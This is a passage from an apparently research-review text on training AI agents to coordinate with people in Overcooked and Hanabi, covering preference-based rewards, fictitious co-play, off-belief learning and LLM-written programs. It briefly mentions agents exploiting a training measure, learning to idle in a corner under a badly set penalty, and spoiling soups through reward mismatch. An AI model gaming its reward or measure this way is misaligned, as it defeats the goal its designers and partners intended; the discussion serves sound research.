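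In Hanabi, an onlooker who sees every hand knows more than either player, so a hint that looks foolish to the onlooker may have been sensible given what the agent could see. Onlookers should therefore see only what the agent saw when they judge whether a decision was reasonable. When one cook blocks another in Overcooked, an onlooker who sees the whole kitchen can better tell which cook had room to move, but only the partner knows how annoying the blocking was.

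### A questionnaire for Overcooked

Suppose a designer wants to use such judgements in the reward for an Overcooked agent that people like cooking with. General questionnaires already exist. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) uses one on fluency, trust, satisfaction and the balance of work, and *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops rating scales with data from 409 people, 94 of whom played Hanabi. But a low trust rating doesn't show what the agent should change, so the designer would do better with a few questions tied to events that a program can count.

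| When | Question | What the answer is for |
|---|---|---|
| Before play | Would you rather handle onions, deliver soup, or do either? | Setting this person's weight on each job |
| During play | A button for "you're in my way" | Deciding which events count as blocking |
| After a game with each of two partners | Which would you rather cook with again? | Fitting the weights |
| Before the last round | Would you rather play with this partner or alone? | Testing the finished agent |

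The third question gives preference comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model can turn them into weights. Let $S$ be a game's soup score and $N$ the number of times the agent blocked the person. The chance of preferring partner A to partner B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(a(S_A - S_B) - b(N_A - N_B)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Suppose the best fit is $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.2$. One block then matters as much as $b/a = 4$ points. A partner with ten soups and eight blocks would be exactly as popular as one with nine soups and three blocks, because the extra soup is worth 20 points and the five extra blocks cost 20. If people answer less consistently, $a$ and $b$ both shrink, but their ratio stays about the same.

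The agent's reward at each timestep would be the soup points, minus 4 for a block, minus a personal weight $c$ whenever it does a job that the person wanted:

$$r_t = r_{\text{soup}} - 4\,[\text{block}] - c\,[\text{takes the person's job}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the event inside it happens and 0 otherwise. The weight $c$ is zero for someone with no preferred job, and the designer could estimate it for others from comparisons in the same way. As in Behavior Shaping, the agent would train with many values of $c$, so one agent could serve different people. Averaging everyone's answers instead would cancel out opposite tastes.

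If a team makes ten soups in 400 timesteps, each timestep is worth about half a point, so the agent should wait up to eight timesteps to avoid a block. If $c$ is 3 for someone who likes delivering, the agent should let them deliver a finished soup when the delay loses the team less than 3 points, but deliver it itself if the soup would otherwise be too late to count.

The weights have to be roughly right. Suppose the person could make five soups alone. With a penalty of 4 points per block, an agent that stood in a corner all game would save 32 points by avoiding eight blocks, but lose five soups worth 100. With a penalty of 15, it would save 120 points, more than the soups are worth, so the agent would learn to stay in the corner.

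Adding people's overall ratings to the soup score would count soups twice, because ratings rise with the number of soups. The fitted formula avoids this only if some games have many soups and many blocks and others have few of both. If the partner that blocks less always delivers more, the comparisons can't show which difference people cared about. Siu and colleagues had this problem in Hanabi, where their measures were too closely related to separate in a single analysis.

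The last question should not be used in training, since an agent can learn to exploit a measure it trains on. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) includes a similar question about whether people preferred playing alone or with an agent. If people still choose to cook alone after the agent has learned to stay out of their way, something that matters to them is probably missing from the list of events.

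## Coordinating with people without training on their play

A questionnaire can only refine an agent that already works reasonably well with people. Carroll and colleagues expected that building such an agent would require human data, and their 2019 results supported this. Since then, several teams have trained agents without records of human play, and these agents also do well with people, so perhaps the records were never needed.

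### Practising with many partners

The best evidence for this comes from DeepMind. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) suspected that self-play agents fail with people because they have trained with too few kinds of partner. Their method, fictitious co-play, first trains 32 self-play agents from different random seeds, so the agents can end up playing differently. It saves a copy of each agent before training, when the agent earns half its final reward, and at the end of training. A new agent then learns a best response to all 96 saved policies, which stay fixed. Because the new agent can't change its partners, it has to adapt to all of them, including the unskilled ones.

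The team tested the agent in Overcooked with 114 people. Each played 20 one-minute games with various agents and, after every second game, said which of the last two partners they preferred. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soups overall, and no other agent beat it in any kitchen. People also preferred it to every alternative, including an agent trained as a best response to a human model.

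However, that human model had learned from very little data. Strouse and colleagues collected five games per kitchen and trained the model on half of them, whereas Carroll and colleagues had 12 to 17 games per kitchen to split the same way. The experiment shows that training an agent with varied partners can work better than training it with a model of human play learned from a few games, but a model learned from more games might have done better.

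Practising with partly trained partners as well as fully trained ones more than doubled the agent's score with a human proxy, from 4.7 soups per game to 10.6. Clumsy partners expose the agent to situations it would never meet with skilled ones. Gessler and colleagues later traced most failures in the original Overcooked to unfamiliar situations, so agents trained with fictitious co-play may have succeeded there without learning much about conventions.

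Newer methods choose the practice partners more deliberately. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes CoMeDi, which trains partners to score badly with one another so that they adopt different conventions. In its Overcooked study, people scored higher with the resulting agent than with an expert human partner, with whom they averaged 3.25, though the evidence is modest (p = 0.045).

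*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) penalises practice partners for getting close to certain situations chosen from earlier games. For example, a partner that has to avoid one side of the kitchen learns another route, and the agent learns to work around it. In a test with 40 people, this agent scored highest in all five kitchens, ahead of fictitious co-play and five other methods. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery. The test didn't include a best response to a human model, so it can't show whether records of people's play would have helped.

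Training with varied partners has helped much less in Hanabi, where players have to interpret each other's hints. For the 2025 Hanabi challenge, Dizdarević and colleagues trained a fictitious co-play agent with 144 partners saved from 36 self-play runs. It averaged 14.01 points with the human proxies, about 4 more than self-play. Strouse and colleagues had warned that complex games might require an unrealistically large collection of partners. A Hanabi hint can mean so many things that 36 runs may never produce the meanings people use.

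### Taking hints at face value

Off-belief learning scored 21.04 in the same challenge, also without human data. It trains an agent not to rely on secret codes, rather than preparing it for many of them. In *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), the agent relies only on what a hint literally reveals, such as that a card is green, and not on any further meaning a convention might give it.

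The agent learns to act as if all past moves had been random, while expecting everyone to play well from now on. Let $\pi_0$ be the random policy and $\pi_1$ the policy in training. The value of a position to a player who has observed $\tau$ is

$$V^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau)}\big[V^{\pi_1}(h)\big]$$

Here $h$ is a full history of the game, including the hidden cards, and $\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau)$ gives the probability of each history if $\pi_0$ had made all the moves so far. A random player is as likely to hint at a useless card as at a playable one, so its hints reveal only their literal content.

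Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, but a barrier hides it from Bob. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove the barrier, or end the game and take 1 point. Bob can guess which pet it is, or decline to guess and take half a point. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10.

Self-play agents use the light as a code. They earn 10 with their own partners, but agents from different runs disagree about half the time on whether "on" means cat or dog, and they lose 10 when they do. Under off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as random. Guessing is then worth 0 on average, so he takes the half point. Using the light is therefore worth 0.5 to Alice, while ending the game is worth 1 and removing the barrier is worth $10 - 5 = 5$. She removes the barrier, and any Bob trained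 the same way then guesses correctly.

In principle, the method gives the same policy in every training run. In two-player Hanabi, agents from different runs averaged 20.85 together without relying on conventions. Repeating the procedure with the first policy in place of the random one lets agents again infer some things from their partners' actions. The second agent treats earlier hints as coming from a player who shares useful facts. After four rounds, agents from different runs scored 23.76 together. The score with a model trained to imitate human players rose from 13.56 to 16.76, compared with 8.55 for Other-Play.

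People in the study by Siu and colleagues also liked off-belief agents, but the study didn't compare them with any agents trained on human play. In the 2025 challenge, a best response to a clone trained on the full dataset scored higher than off-belief agents did.

This kind of reasoning can't establish some conventions, though. In the corridor, two people choose a side at the same moment, so there are no past moves to reinterpret, and off-belief learning becomes ordinary self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest treating simultaneous moves as if one player went first, unseen by the other. The second walker would then assume that the first had chosen at random, find both sides equally good and also choose at random. With this change, the method gives a unique policy, but its agents still collide half the time. An agent can't work out which side people keep to from the rules of the game, because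 that depends on the people.

The method also doesn't let players establish a convention during a game, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. If a person consistently uses colour hints to mean "play this", an agent that treats past moves as random will never learn the pattern.

### Agreeing on a strategy in words

People often coordinate by telling each other what they plan to do. In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, Hu and Sadigh (2023) trained Hanabi agents to follow a short written instruction. One instruction was to play the cards the agent's partner had identified by colour, and another was to play those identified by rank.

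For each possible move, the program gave a language model the instruction and the partner's last move, and asked whether the agent should make the move. The answers, scored 1 for yes and 0 for no, became a set of action probabilities $p_{\mathrm{LLM}}$. During training, the agent chose the action with the highest

$$Q(\tau,a) + \lambda \log p_{\mathrm{LLM}}(a \mid \tau)$$

This is the rule from piKL3, with a language model's advice in place of a clone of human players. The advice can be crude, since the agent learns what it leaves out through reinforcement learning. In a simpler game, the instruction was to pick the same numbered ball as the partner, and the agent learned by itself that a repeated number meant no good balls were left.

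Ten people then played Hanabi with an ordinary agent and with both instructed agents, but saw the instruction for only one of the two.

| Partner | Average score | Games that ended with all lives lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 9.80 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction hidden | 7.80 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction shown | 18.70 | 1 of 10 |

Even with so few games, the difference of almost 11 points between the last two rows is unlikely to be due to chance. The agents in those rows had trained in the same way, so the gain came from what the person knew. Hu and Sadigh didn't test whether a description of the ordinary agent's habits would have helped as much. That agent mixed colour and rank hints, which would have made its strategy harder to describe.

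Language models don't reliably agree on conventions with each other. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested a range of models, mostly from before 2026, on the cat-and-dog game. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro switched on the light to mean a cat, and GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog. Each model had described its own choice as the usual one. Some models wrote programs that matched the signals to the animals in alphabetical order, which reverses in German, where *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

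A short shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions got the models to remove the barrier. The same instruction made them too cautious in games where players had to form a convention as they went along.

### Programs that guide self-play

Chirra and colleagues had better results with newer models that could test and revise their work. They used coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running programs. Each agent received the rules of a game and had up to two hours to write a program that would play with an unknown partner. It could test the program only by pairing it with copies of itself, and had no access to the internet or the simulator's source code. The finished program played without further help from the language model.

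Programs from separate runs worked together better than agents from earlier methods in all six kitchens of OvercookedV2, a harder version of the game in which players see only part of the kitchen. In one kitchen, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 218 points in cross-play, compared with 23 for fictitious co-play. Revision improved cross-play over the first drafts in all 30 combinations of model and game that the team compared.

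In Hanabi, the programs were compatible with one another but not especially strong, probably because it is hard to write code that keeps track of everything a long game reveals. The team therefore trained a neural network in self-play and used a program to guide it. The hybrid's loss is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{self-play}}(\theta) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_{\text{program}} \mid \tau)\big]$$

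where the first term falls as the game score rises, and $a_{\text{program}}$ is the move the program would make in the same situation. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the added loss is 0.02 if the network gives that move a probability of 0.9, and 0.92 if it gives it 0.01. Because the program picks a single move, the added term is $\lambda$ times the KL divergence with the program first and the network second. HDR-IPPO uses the same order, with a clone of human players in the program's place.

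The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi. The bots in the third column are proxies from the 2025 challenge, and the bot in the last column follows the beginners' level of the H-Group conventions. The programs in the last three rows came from GPT-6 Astra.

| Agent | Same method, other runs | Bots trained on human games | Bot that follows written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, original version | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
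| Off-belief learning, PPO version | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |
| Program, no conventions supplied | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| Program, conventions supplied | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Hybrid, conventions supplied | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The hybrid even scored slightly higher with the rule-following bot than that bot scores with a copy of itself (21.05). A hybrid guided by Fable's programs scored a little lower, at 20.98 with the bots trained on human games and 21.69 with the rule-following bot.

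The conventions include moves that trial and error seems unlikely to find. For example, in a finesse, a player hints at a card that isn't playable yet, and the next player infers that they must hold the missing card and plays it without being told what it is. In three-player games, GPT-6 Astra's programs completed none of the available finesses without the text and 32% with it. The hybrid completed 45%, close to the rule-following bot's 48%.

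### Written rules are human data too

None of these agents trained on records of human play, but the hybrid depended on people because players wrote the H-Group text. Even the programs written without the text had some human help, because language models learn from human writing. When Chirra and colleagues quizzed four models on the conventions without showing them the text, the models earned 83% to 89% of the available points. They did worse at applying the conventions to worked examples, earning 42% to 75%.

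The gap between 21.97 and 5.19 therefore mostly shows the value of sharing a rulebook with one's partner. Off-belief learning agents did not have the rulebook and are designed to avoid guessing at such rules.

The comparison with bots trained on human games is fairer, and there the hybrid beats off-belief learning by only about 2 points. It is also unclear how much of that lead came from the text. GPT-6 Astra's programs scored almost the same with these bots whether or not the model was given the conventions, and the team didn't report a hybrid guided by a program written without the conventions. Such a hybrid would show whether the text matters here or whether any sensible program would work as well.

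The hybrid's 21.75 can't be compared with the 22.59 that a best response to a clone of the full dataset scored in the 2025 challenge. Off-belief learning scored 21.04 in that challenge but 19.70 in the hybrid's paper, and the proxies' scores with their own copies also differ between the two papers. It is not yet known whether a page of rules can replace 100,000 recorded games.

### Bots as stand-ins for people

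Bots are most useful for ruling methods out. The two versions of off-belief learning did almost equally well in cross-play but were nearly 5 points apart with the bots trained on human games, a difference that cross-play scores alone would not have shown. The original version looks like a good partner with those bots and a terrible one with the rule-following bot. Each result covers only one kind of partner, and both kinds come from a community of enthusiasts. A beginner who has never heard of a finesse might do better with an agent that takes hints literally.

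Researchers have tested the same agents in Overcooked with both proxies and people. Fictitious co-play and state blocking each outperformed the methods they were compared with in both tests, so a proxy can be a reasonable guide to which agent is better. However, the difference between agents can be larger with a proxy than with people, as it was for Carroll and colleagues.

Tests with bots also can't show how an explanation affects a human partner. In Hu and Sadigh's experiment, showing people a short instruction more than doubled the score, but a fixed bot would have played the same way regardless of the instruction. Chirra and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real-world settings. To get that evidence, they would need to run the hybrid with human players, with and without telling the players which conventions it follows.

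### What is left for feedback

All these methods assume that the designer already knows the goal. A fictitious co-play agent trained only to score points can therefore spoil a tomato soup by adding onions, as Yu and colleagues found. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method may produce poor partners if the reward doesn't match how people approach the task.

Their study also shows that people care about more than the score. People delivered about as many soups with an agent trained as the best response to a human model as with agents trained in a group with one another, but they significantly preferred the first. Practice with a human model had apparently made it more pleasant to work with.

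*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes a compromise in which a model is trained to generate many kinds of simulated partner, then fine-tuned on a small amount of human play. This could make the simulated partners more realistic, but it wouldn't show which agent people would rather play with.

Strouse and colleagues suggest using human preferences to fine-tune agents or to filter them before release. Filtering is simpler. Designers can train several agents that score about equally well, such as one that uses colour hints and one that uses rank hints, and ask people which they would rather play with. If 60% of people prefer one of two agents, about 100 independent comparisons are enough to be fairly sure that the preference isn't due to chance, far fewer than the 5,500 that Christiano and colleagues collected for each Atari game. Choosing between a few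 finished agents also allows little overoptimisation. But filtering can only select from existing agents, so if every candidate puts onins in the tomato soup, the designers will have to use people's judgements in training.
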